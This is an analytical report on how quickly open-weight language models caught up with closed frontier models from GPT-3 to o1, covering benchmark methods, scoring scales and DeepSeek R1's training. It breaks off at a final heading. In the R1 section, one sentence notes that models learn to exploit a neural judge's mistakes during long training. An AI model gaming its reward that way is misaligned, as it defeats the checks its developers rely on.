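Willison described an early case in which Artificial Analysis ran the same test on one open model hosted by different companies. Six hosts each scored 93.3%, Amazon 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80%. The lowest score, 36.7%, came from CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed versions of open models, so its customers weren't using the original weights.

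Artificial Analysis now measures the problem regularly. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* explains that the company runs the official weights on its own hardware with the developer's recommended settings. It then gives each host the same three tests, covering tool use, hard reasoning and recall from long documents, and expresses the host's score as a percentage of the score from its own setup.

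In the first results, published in August 2026, Artificial Analysis found that the most restrictive hosts of GLM-5.2 got half the reference score or less on hard reasoning questions, because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Some hosts of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool use, compared with 37% for the reference, because they handled its tool calls differently.

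Errors of that size could change a lag by months. If a host halved a model's score of 35% on Humanity's Last Exam, the model would look about seven months older at the pace of progress Stanford HAI reports for that test. But most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service did slightly better. Testers can largely avoid the problem by using the developer's service or running the weights privately, as CAISI and SemiAnalysis did.

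### Longer thinking

Unlike earlier models, reasoning models have a setting that lets users make them think for longer, which usually raises the score without changing the weights. On Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* page, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 324 on the Progress Index at its maximum effort and 319 at the next setting down. Four other open models score between those two.

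Artificial Analysis plots each model's highest-scoring setting and lets reasoning models generate as many tokens as their makers allow. Lags based on its data therefore compare the models' best scores, regardless of how many reasoning tokens each one used. According to Artificial Analysis, Kimi K2.6 used about 160 million reasoning tokens to complete the index, while GPT-5.4 used about 110 million. If Kimi K2.6 were limited to GPT-5.4's total, it would probably score lower and its lag would grow.

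It is hard to tell how much of an open model's progress comes from thinking longer. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 wrote 120,000 tokens per task, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2.6, and took about two and a half times as long as Claude Fable 5. But on the full index, Kimi K3 scored much higher than K2.6 while writing 21% fewer tokens, so longer answers can't explain that improvement.

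A spending limit would favour open models instead. In June 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task on the index, while GPT-5.5 cost $0.99. DeepSeek's model scored 11 points lower, but a customer could have run it more than 20 times for the same price.

### One scale for all years or new tests for each era

To deal with saturated tests when comparing 2023 with 2026, analysts can either choose new tests for each era, as SemiAnalysis did, or place all models on one statistical scale, such as the ECI.

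Using new tests in each era keeps the best models' scores well apart, but it also changes what "catching up" means. An open model had to match its rival at school mathematics and general knowledge in the first SemiAnalysis era, and at software engineering and research in the last. If some of these skills are easier to copy than others, the measured lag can shrink because the analysts changed the tests.

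RedMonk's study has a similar limitation. It covers older and newer benchmarks separately, but includes only those with a long enough history to show a trend. That leaves out the newest and hardest tests, where open models have often done worst, so its estimates of recent lags, at one to three months, are probably too short.

A single scale keeps the definition of a match constant. The newsletter writer datamager (2026) built one from archived Artificial Analysis results, fixing the December 2024 version of o1 at 1,200 points. Older scores stayed the same when new tests arrived, even after a version change that moved Artificial Analysis's published scores by 30% on average. On this scale, open models reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, about five months after its release. The gap was smallest in July, when Kimi K3 scored 1,846 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,900.

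A scale of this kind still depends on a chain of comparisons. Testers seldom run a 2023 model on a 2026 benchmark, so the scale connects the two years only through the models and tests in between, and errors can build up along the way. This is a serious problem when estimating how much better Claude Fable 5 is than GPT-4. It matters less for the lag, which compares models released within a year or so of each other, because those models have often been tested on many of the same benchmarks.

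A single number may not be able to describe ability at all. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that progress looks like a steady line on the ECI but an accelerating curve when measured by time horizon. Stretching the scale this way changes the score gap but not the backward-looking lag, because the models stay in the same order.

The mix of skills tested can change the measured lag because it affects which model ranks higher. A single scale can show whether the overall lag changed after o1, but not which skills became easier to copy.

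## How long it took to match GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Open developers took about two years to match GPT-3 and more than a year to match GPT-4, so the common view that catching up took a long time before reasoning training is right for those two models. It is less certain for GPT-3.5 and wrong for GPT-4o, OpenAI's last flagship before o1. Each interval depends on how good an open model has to be to count as a match.

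| Closed model | Lenient match | Strict match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B: 23 months | A clearly better model that anyone could download: over 29 months |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B: 9 months | Llama 3.1 405B: 17 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2: 14 months | Llama 3.1 405B: 16 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B: 71 days | DeepSeek V3: 7.5 months |

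### GPT-3 and the models of its size

Ben Cottier traced how other developers caught up with GPT-3 in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies finished in late 2022. He counted a model as a replica if it had the same architecture as GPT-3 and its benchmark results differed by no more than 2%. Meta's OPT-175B was the first to meet this definition, in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper.

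OPT has as many parameters as GPT-3 but only just met Cottier's 2% limit for matching it, which he calls somewhat arbitrary. Its accuracy was about 2% lower on average across the 14 benchmarks on which both were tested. Researchers also had to apply to Meta for the weights, and Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of people could get them.

Three other open projects came close in 2022:

- GPT-NeoX-20B, from the independent research collective EleutherAI, was the only other explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3. It fell short.
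- BLOOM, from the BigScience collaboration, was similar to GPT-3, and anyone could download it.
- GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, was probably better than GPT-3 with a quarter fewer parameters, but users needed approval to download it.

In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no model was both uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and immediately available to everyone. By that standard, the lag was already more than 29 months. Meta's first LLaMA models may have ended the lag in February 2023, although their licence ruled out commercial use.

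Size was a poor guide to quality because a model also needs enough text to learn from. A common approximation for the computing power that training takes is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3.1 × 10²³ operations. In March 2022, DeepMind published research suggesting that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. By its formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens should match GPT-3 with a third of the compute.

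Meta's later models show the same effect. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have the same number of parameters, but Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. In the data for its 2026 study, Epoch AI gives them ECI scores of 113.1 and 122.7, though later refits of the index differ slightly. The extra text probably accounts for much of the difference, but Meta also had nine months to improve its methods.

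Closed rivals caught up with GPT-3 sooner than open-weight models did. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but didn't publish anything about it for another year. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. These intervals measure only how long the companies took to build a better model, because neither released its model to the public at the time.

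### GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 Turbo is hard to time because OpenAI kept changing it and later withdrew the earliest versions. Epoch AI has scores for two later ones, which differ by almost 4 points:

| Model | Release of this version | ECI | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 117.9 | 110.2 to 122.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25 January 2024 | 114.2 | 106.0 to 118.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 18 July 2023 | 113.1 | 109.1 to 116.8 |
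| Mixtral 8x7B | 11 December 2023 | 117.7 | 114.6 to 121.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 18 April 2024 | 122.7 | 120.5 to 126.6 |

Llama 2 70B came out less than five months after OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers, but it scores below both versions of that model. Mixtral, which matches the better version, came out 9.4 months after the API opened and just over a year after ChatGPT. Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, had reached almost the same score three weeks before Mixtral.

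If catching up means clearly beating GPT-3.5 Turbo, the lag is 13.6 months. Llama 3 70B was the first open model to do so, scoring just above the top of GPT-3.5 Turbo's interval. Cloutier and colleagues got a lag of nearly 17 months because they used Llama 3.1 405B as the match, but the ECI evidence suggests that an open model had caught up well before then.

GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, can't show when open-weight models matched GPT-3.5, because the models scored too close to random guessing. Epoch AI measured 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 29% for Mixtral and 25% for Llama 2 70B. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

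### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It scores 126.0 on the ECI, and three open models released in 2024 scored about as high or higher. DeepSeek-V2 came first, on 7 May, with 124.4, which Epoch AI counts as a match because the difference is within the uncertainty. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B followed on 7 June with 125.7, and Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July with 129.1. The lag is therefore 13.8, 14.8 or 16.3 months, depending on which model is taken as the match.

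The choice of GPT-4 version makes a bigger difference. OpenAI's June 2023 update scores 121.8 on the ECI, 4 points below the original. Llama 3 70B passed it in April 2024, ten months after the update. Epoch AI's science results also use the June version, which got 33% on GPQA Diamond. Mixtral 8x22B matched that in April 2024, and Llama 3 70B got 38% the same week.

The lag can almost disappear if the closed model is chosen carelessly. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) presents Llama 3 70B as equal to or better than closed models released only a few months earlier, such as Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Sonnet was only six weeks older, but it was Anthropic's mid-sized model and scores 6 points below the original GPT-4 on the ECI. Gemini 1.5 Pro is a fairer comparison, and Llama 3 70B scores nearly 5 points below it.

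GPT-4o was released on 13 May 2024, and the two main candidates for matching it came out further apart. Llama 3.1 405B is ahead of GPT-4o by 0.1 points on the ECI and by 51% to 49% on GPQA Diamond. These leads are far too small to be reliable, but together with Raschka's figures they support treating Llama as a match, 71 days after GPT-4o's release. Llama was clearly behind in the SemiAnalysis tests, so by that measure the first match was DeepSeek V3, released on 26 December. DeepSeek V3 is 4 points ahead of GPT-4o on the ECI, and Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with less than a tenth of Llama's compute.

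### Google and Anthropic needed about a year too

The best-funded closed companies took nearly as long to match GPT-4 as open-weight models did, so the 16-month delay for open-weight models probably wasn't mainly due to their openness.

Anthropic's Claude 2, from July 2023, scores 119.5 on the ECI, and Claude 2.1, from that November, scores slightly less. Anthropic matched GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus, announced on 4 March 2024, 356 days after GPT-4. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, from December 2023, scores 9 points below GPT-4, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 127.3, just above it. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, 11 months after GPT-4, but Epoch AI scored the May version, which makes the lag 14 months. Google's larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra, also available from February 2024, may have matched GPT-4 sooner.

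Llama 3.1 405B came out 141 days after Claude 3 Opus, so Anthropic also lacked a GPT-4 equivalent for about 70% of the time it took an open one to appear. The lag was long mostly because OpenAI was so far ahead of everyone.

That lead didn't last. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed GPT-4o on the ECI after 38 days, and an updated Gemini 1.5 Pro passed it after about four months. In October, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* that the annual *State of AI* report had reached the same conclusion.

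### Epoch AI's one-year estimate

Cottier later led the November 2024 Epoch AI report that gave the 16-month figure for Llama 3.1 405B. According to TIME, his team compared the benchmark results and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. Cottier said the best open model performed as well as closed models, "but with a lag of about one year".

That was a rough middle value. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a range of 5 to 22 months from the same report, depending on the task. The lag can vary widely even within one test. These are the intervals on GPQA Diamond, using Epoch AI's scores:

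| Closed model | Score | Open-weight model that matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 33% | Mixtral 8x22B, 33% | 10 months |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 43% | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 43% | 7 months |
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 48% | Llama 3.1 405B, 51% | 5 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 49% | Llama 3.1 405B, 51% | 2 months |

Most of these scores have a standard error of 2 or 3 points, so another run could change which model was the first to match. The lags are best read as upper limits.

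Epoch AI's 2025 study also found a long wait for GPT-4. Its average is three months, much lower than the earlier one-year estimate, because it includes the weeks in mid-2024 when open and closed models were level, as well as the faster matches of 2025.

TIME suggested that the gap could shrink further if Meta made Llama 4 open. Meta did so in April 2025, but Llama 4 Maverick scores 133.1 on the ECI, the same as DeepSeek V3 from December 2024 and almost 10 points below o1. DeepSeek narrowed the gap instead. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks.

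### Why the lag was both 71 days and 16 months

Both figures for Llama 3.1 405B end on 23 July 2024, but the 16 months are counted from the release of GPT-4 and the 71 days from that of GPT-4o. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 and scores only 3 points higher on the ECI. That is a gain of about 2.5 points a year, less than half the usual 6 for non-reasoning models.

When the frontier is this flat, a tiny change in the level that counts as "the frontier" moves the starting date a long way:

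| Closed model | ECI | Release | Time until Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.0 | 14 March 2023 | 497 days |
| Claude 3 Opus | 127.0 | 4 March 2024 | 141 days |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | 127.6 | 9 April 2024 | 105 days |
| GPT-4o | 128.9 | 13 May 2024 | 71 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 20 June 2024 | Llama scored 1 point lower |

Between the first two rows, one ECI point corresponds to 356 days. The data are too imprecise to support that figure, because GPT-4's uncertainty interval, 121.5 to 134.0, is three times as wide as the total rise in ECI across the table.

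A missing score also makes the step look sharper than it was. Epoch AI has no ECI score for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 10 percentage points higher than the June version of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond. If GPT-4 Turbo belongs between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, there was an intermediate level that Llama took 260 days to match.

Scores on some other tests rose more steadily over these months, so "plateau" describes the general index well but not every skill. The best score by a closed model on GPQA Diamond climbed well above GPT-4's, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better than GPT-4 on WeirdML.

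Closed developers were improving their models in other ways. Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024) estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, GPT-4o about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. OpenAI doesn't publish parameter counts, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. By late 2024, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o.

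Erdil attributes the change partly to the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Running a model for customers had become a large part of the cost of a model, so companies had good reason to train smaller models on more text. DeepMind's 2022 research also supported doing this. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic also distilled their new models from larger ones.

Benchmark scores don't measure progress in making models cheaper to run. If Erdil's estimate is right, Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4o's score with about twice as many parameters, so it may have cost more to run.

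### How much of the difference between eras the plateau explains

The plateau affects backward-looking lags most. The lag on 1 July 2024 was almost 16 months, but it would have been about four months if the frontier had been advancing as fast as it has since o1.

The plateau can't explain the 16 months for GPT-4 in the same way, because that count ends when an open model reaches GPT-4's score, however slowly newer closed models improve. But it did leave open developers with a smaller gap to close next time. When GPT-4 came out, the best open model with an ECI score, LLaMA-65B, was 16.6 points behind. When o1-preview came out 18 months later, Llama 3.1 405B was 6.9 points behind.

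Open models needed 16.3 months to gain the first 16.6 points, or about a month per point. A rough calculation can separate the effects if we assume that they would have kept that pace, and take DeepSeek-R1 as the match for o1-preview:

| Case | Score gap at release | Catch-up lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as it happened | 16.6 points | 16.3 months |
| o1-preview, if closed models had gained 6 points a year since GPT-4 | 11.9 points | 11.7 months |
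| o1-preview, with the plateau but no faster catch-up | 6.9 points | 6.8 months |
| o1-preview, as it happened | 6.9 points | 4.3 months |

The lag fell by 12 months in total. The plateau accounts for about 5 of those months, which is the difference between the second and third rows. Open developers would have gained another 4 to 5 months even if the leader had kept improving at the usual rate. The remaining 2.5 months came from open developers catching up faster after o1.

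The plateau explains about two fifths of the fall, and faster catching up explains perhaps one fifth. These shares depend on assumptions, including the one in the second row that o1-preview would have added the same number of points to a higher starting level. If matching o1-preview took 8.5 months, as on the SemiAnalysis tests, followers gained each point more slowly than in the GPT-4 years, and faster catching up explains none of the fall.

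### What held followers back

Cottier found that the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was getting enough computing power, followed by getting skilled engineers. He estimates that the final training run cost OpenAI $12 million (range $5 million to $33 million) and that the total, including experiments and failed attempts, was about $49 million. Across similar projects, compute cost around 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text.

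Waiting made it cheaper to match GPT-3. Two years later, the final training run for Meta's OPT-175B cost an estimated $1.7 million, about a seventh as much as GPT-3's. Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI had used, and it could draw on open-source training software that hadn't existed in 2020.

Money and skill could partly substitute for each other. Cottier thought only the top three to seven AI companies could have replicated GPT-3 with a compute budget of about $2 million, because nearly everything had to work the first time. With $10 million, a team could afford mistakes, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have managed it.

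A shortage of information explains much less of the 23-month lag. Cottier estimates that the lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks, and that gathering enough text delayed EleutherAI by another month. Copying OpenAI's published training settings saved EleutherAI about a month.

Google and DeepMind, by contrast, already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier thinks they lacked only the insight that scaling up language models would improve them so predictably. They got that insight from GPT-3. He estimates that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to make the same discovery, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

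GPT-4 was more expensive to match than GPT-3 because it took nearly 70 times as much compute to train. Llama 2 70B used about a twenty-fifth of GPT-4's compute, so its low score is unsurprising. A year later, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 47 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Mistral had far less money than Meta and spent under €20 million on its closed model Mistral Large in early 2024. Mistral Large scored 5 points below GPT-4 on the ECI.

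But getting close to GPT-4 no longer required a budget on Meta's scale. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V2 came within 2 points of GPT-4 two months before Llama 3.1 405B appeared, with about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. DeepSeek reduced the compute needed for training by using a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters work on each token. DeepSeek-V2 was trained on 8 trillion tokens with only 21 billion parameters active at a time.

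Open developers matched GPT-4 several months faster than they had matched GPT-3, even though OpenAI had published GPT-3's design and training settings and kept GPT-4's secret. One likely reason is that many more developers were trying. Cottier found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up its rivals, and ChatGPT brought far more publicity than GPT-3 had.

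## How long it took to match o1

Open developers caught up with o1 much faster than with GPT-4, but the measured lag ranges from 46 days to nearly 11 months, depending on which version of o1 and which open model are compared.

| Start | End | Lag | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 (no weights) | 69 days | DeepSeek's own mathematics scores |
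| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days | Thresholds on several benchmarks |
| Full o1, 5 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 46 days | Scores in DeepSeek's paper |
| o1-preview | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 258 days | SemiAnalysis composite |
| o1-preview | gpt-oss-120b, 5 August 2025 | 327 days | WeirdML |

DeepSeek had a working reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, in its chat app 69 days after o1-preview came out, but nobody could download it. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January, 130 days after o1-preview. The next day, Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* told readers to "ring the true o1 replication bells".

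The 46-day lag is a poor measure of how long copying takes, because the two companies were working in parallel. DeepSeek had shown its preview two weeks before OpenAI released the full o1. DeepSeek's paper compares R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI dated 17 December, and measuring from that date would make the lag 34 days.

The 258-day figure comes from Cloutier and colleagues, who may have tested the December o1 instead of o1-preview. The May update of R1 also scores close to the full o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with 142.0 points to o1's 142.7. If the update is the right match for the full o1, the lag is 174 days, or nearly six months. Overall, it took about four months to match o1-preview and up to six to match the full o1, except on tests where R1 did unusually badly.

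### The long wait on WeirdML

In WeirdML, one of those tests, a language model must write a program that trains a small machine-learning model on an odd dataset. One task is to recognise shapes from scattered points, and another is to predict who won a beginners' chess game from the list of moves. According to the project's website, *WeirdML*, the program has two minutes to run on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The language model gets five attempts, receives its accuracy and any error messages after each of the first four, and is scored on its best attempt.

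R1 was the first capable open reasoning model on this test, but neither it nor its May update reached o1's score. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 had roughly caught up with DeepSeek by summer 2025, 11 months after o1-preview's release, but had not surpassed it.

Open models probably caught up with o1 at almost the same time. Ihle later described a score of 43.2% as comparable to o1's. Ullah reported on the website Aigazine that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 42.1%, second among open models to gpt-oss-120b. So gpt-oss-120b scored more than 42.1%, putting it at or very near o1's level. It came out on 5 August 2025, 327 days after o1-preview and eight months after the full o1.

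But gpt-oss-120b is OpenAI's own model, so its release shows little about how fast OpenAI's rivals were learning. OpenAI placed it between its small closed reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, and close to the latter. The first rival open model known to have come close to o1 was Kimi K2 Thinking, on 6 November 2025, almost 14 months after o1-preview. It was still about a point short.

The starting level on WeirdML is also uncertain, because timing the catch-up on the benchmark's first version would have meant starting from a different model. On that version's six tasks, the archived *WeirdML Benchmark* page lists an average of 48.8% for o1-preview and 50.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model. Claude led because of one task, recognising handwritten digits from very few labelled examples, on which it scored 80% and o1-preview scored 36%. Without that task, o1-preview would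 have led by 51% to 45%. On the second version, which has many more tasks, o1-preview was well ahead of Claude.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that DeepSeek trained. R1-Zero was an experiment to test whether reinforcement learning alone could teach a model to reason, and R1 was the version for users.

R1-Zero started from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3, with no examples of good reasoning to imitate. DeepSeek instructed it only to write its thinking between one pair of markers and its answer between another. A program then gave two rewards of equal weight:

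- an accuracy reward, if the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known solution or the code passed its tests
- a format reward, if the model had used the markers properly

DeepSeek did not judge the reasoning itself in this scheme. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check automatically. It also avoided using another neural network as the judge because it had found that models learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes during long training runs.

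To turn rewards into learning, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a problem four times and gets it right once. In this simplified example, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

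| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | +1.73 |
| B (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 |
| C (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 |
| D (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 |

Training makes answer A much more likely, because it was a rare success, and makes the other three less likely. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing about accuracy from that problem.

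The quality of the pretrained model matters so much because a weak model fails nearly every hard problem, so most groups of attempts contain no success to reinforce. Erdil pointed out in an analysis for Epoch AI that reinforcement learning works much better on a model that already performs well.

GRPO then adjusts the model to raise this quantity:

objective = average over the group of min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage) − β × drift

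The ratio is the updated model's probability of writing the answer, divided by the probability at the time the answer was generated. Clipping stops a single batch from changing the model too much. With a limit of 20%, raising the probability of answer A by 20% increases its term from 1.73 to 2.08, and raising it further does not increase the term. The drift term measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. DeepSeek set β at just 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over the run.

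The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network to predict the final reward from a half-written answer. This network is usually about as large as the model, so it takes a lot of memory and computing power. The prediction is also very difficult for long reasoning, because the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO gets its baseline from the other answers in the group, so it doesn't need the second network.

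DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's reasoning became much longer, and words associated with checking, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common.

Guo and colleagues say that V3's pretraining text contained a large amount of mathematics and code with worked reasoning, so the model could already produce plausible solutions. Reinforcement learning then picked out and strengthened the good ones.

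### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read and did badly at ordinary requests. DeepSeek went back to the pretrained V3 and built R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable reasoning examples. Most of the work was cleaning up correct answers from R1-Zero, with rewriting by V3 and checks by people.
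2. It repeated the reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the pretrained V3 on the whole set.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning. For the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, this included general requests, with neural networks judging helpfulness and safety.

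The scores after each stage show what the extra work achieved:

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | ArenaHard (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 53.6% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 66.1% | 77.0% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 70.7% | 73.2% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 71.2% | 75.6% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 92.3% |

R1-Zero was already within 2 points of R1 in mathematics and was better at science. The later stages mostly made the model pleasant to use. DeepSeek therefore matched o1 on reasoning tests with the simple part of the recipe, which was a strong pretrained model, problems with checkable answers and many attempts. DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from stage 3 to train several smaller models.

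### R1 and o1 on the same tests

| Test | o1 (December 2024) | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
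| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 90.2% | 92.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

Erdil counted 11 results in DeepSeek's table with scores for both models, and o1 was ahead on six. Two of those six are the rating and the percentile from the same Codeforces contests, so counting them once leaves the models tied at five each. Erdil still thought o1 was probably slightly better overall, because developers tend to publish results that favour their own models. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because OpenAI's API is hard to reach from mainland China.

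Most of the differences are small except on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, so DeepSeek had matched OpenAI more closely in reasoning than in factual knowledge. R1's weakness on SimpleQA probably came from pretraining, because GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, also beat R1, scoring 38.2%.

The software-repair result makes both models look better than they are, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.8% on the same test without being a reasoning model. Guo and colleagues explain that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because such tests are slow to run.

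On 24 January 2025, R1 also tied for first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. This ranking adjusted for differences in style.

The prices were much further apart, with DeepSeek charging $2.20 per million output tokens and OpenAI charging $60. Erdil attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin rather than to a more efficient model.

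### What R1 cost to train

Training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and training R1 took about 80 more. The two final runs lasted less than 12 days, so they account for little of the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and R1. DeepSeek estimates that the runs cost $294,000, including creating the training examples, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That is about 6% of the $5.3 million that Erdil calculated for pretraining V3. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments.

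Before DeepSeek published its own figure, Erdil estimated that the same work cost about $1 million. He had to guess the number of answers per step from DeepSeek's earlier research. He used 65,536, but the real number was 512. He had warned that this guess was the largest uncertainty in his calculation.

Epoch AI estimates that training the May version of R1 took a total of 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Pretraining its base model, V3, accounts for about 3.3 × 10²⁴ of that. Epoch AI's estimate for o1 is about ten times higher, at 4 × 10²⁵, but it labels this figure speculative because OpenAI has published almost nothing to base it on. If the tenfold difference is real, it probably comes more from the base models than from the reasoning training.

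R1 also came out at a good time. The blogger thezvi, in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, argued that developers had only just begun to scale up reinforcement learning, so a follower could still do it cheaply. R1 arrived just before a series of American releases, including OpenAI's o3-mini 11 days later, and within two weeks it was clear that American companies were still ahead.

### What DeepSeek already knew

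OpenAI's release of o1 showed its rivals that the approach worked, which was the most valuable thing for them to know. OpenAI also told them that o1 had learned to use its chain of thought through large-scale reinforcement learning, and that scores kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think. It kept the algorithm and the training problems secret, and hid the full reasoning traces from users.

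DeepSeek already had a reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1-preview. It had used GRPO to raise a small model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 82.9% to 88.2%. It also made its pretrained models better and cheaper during 2024. Erdil concluded that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients that year, and that most of the difficulty was in getting a model like V3.

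DeepSeek still had to discover that rewarding only the final answer, on a large enough scale, produces long and careful reasoning. Guo and colleagues credit this discovery to Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo. It wasn't obvious from the public clues, because OpenAI's best-known paper on the subject had rewarded individual steps of reasoning. DeepSeek turned out not to need those step-by-step rewards.

DeepSeek may also have had accidental help. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say DeepSeek didn't add such text deliberately. DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had used after comments from reviewers at Nature, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek says V3's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, two months before o1-preview was released. If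 so, these pages could have taught V3 to imitate GPT-4's answers but not o1's.

OpenAI's head start may have been longer than the gap between release dates. In November 2023 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that some OpenAI staff saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough because it could solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project had become Strawberry, the code name that the press later linked to o1. If these reports describe an early form of o1's method, OpenAI had it at least 14 months before DeepSeek released R1. But that interval runs from an early experiment to a finished model, and DeepSeek had published its own early experiment, GRPO on mathematics problems, by February 2024.

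### Google, Anthropic and xAI

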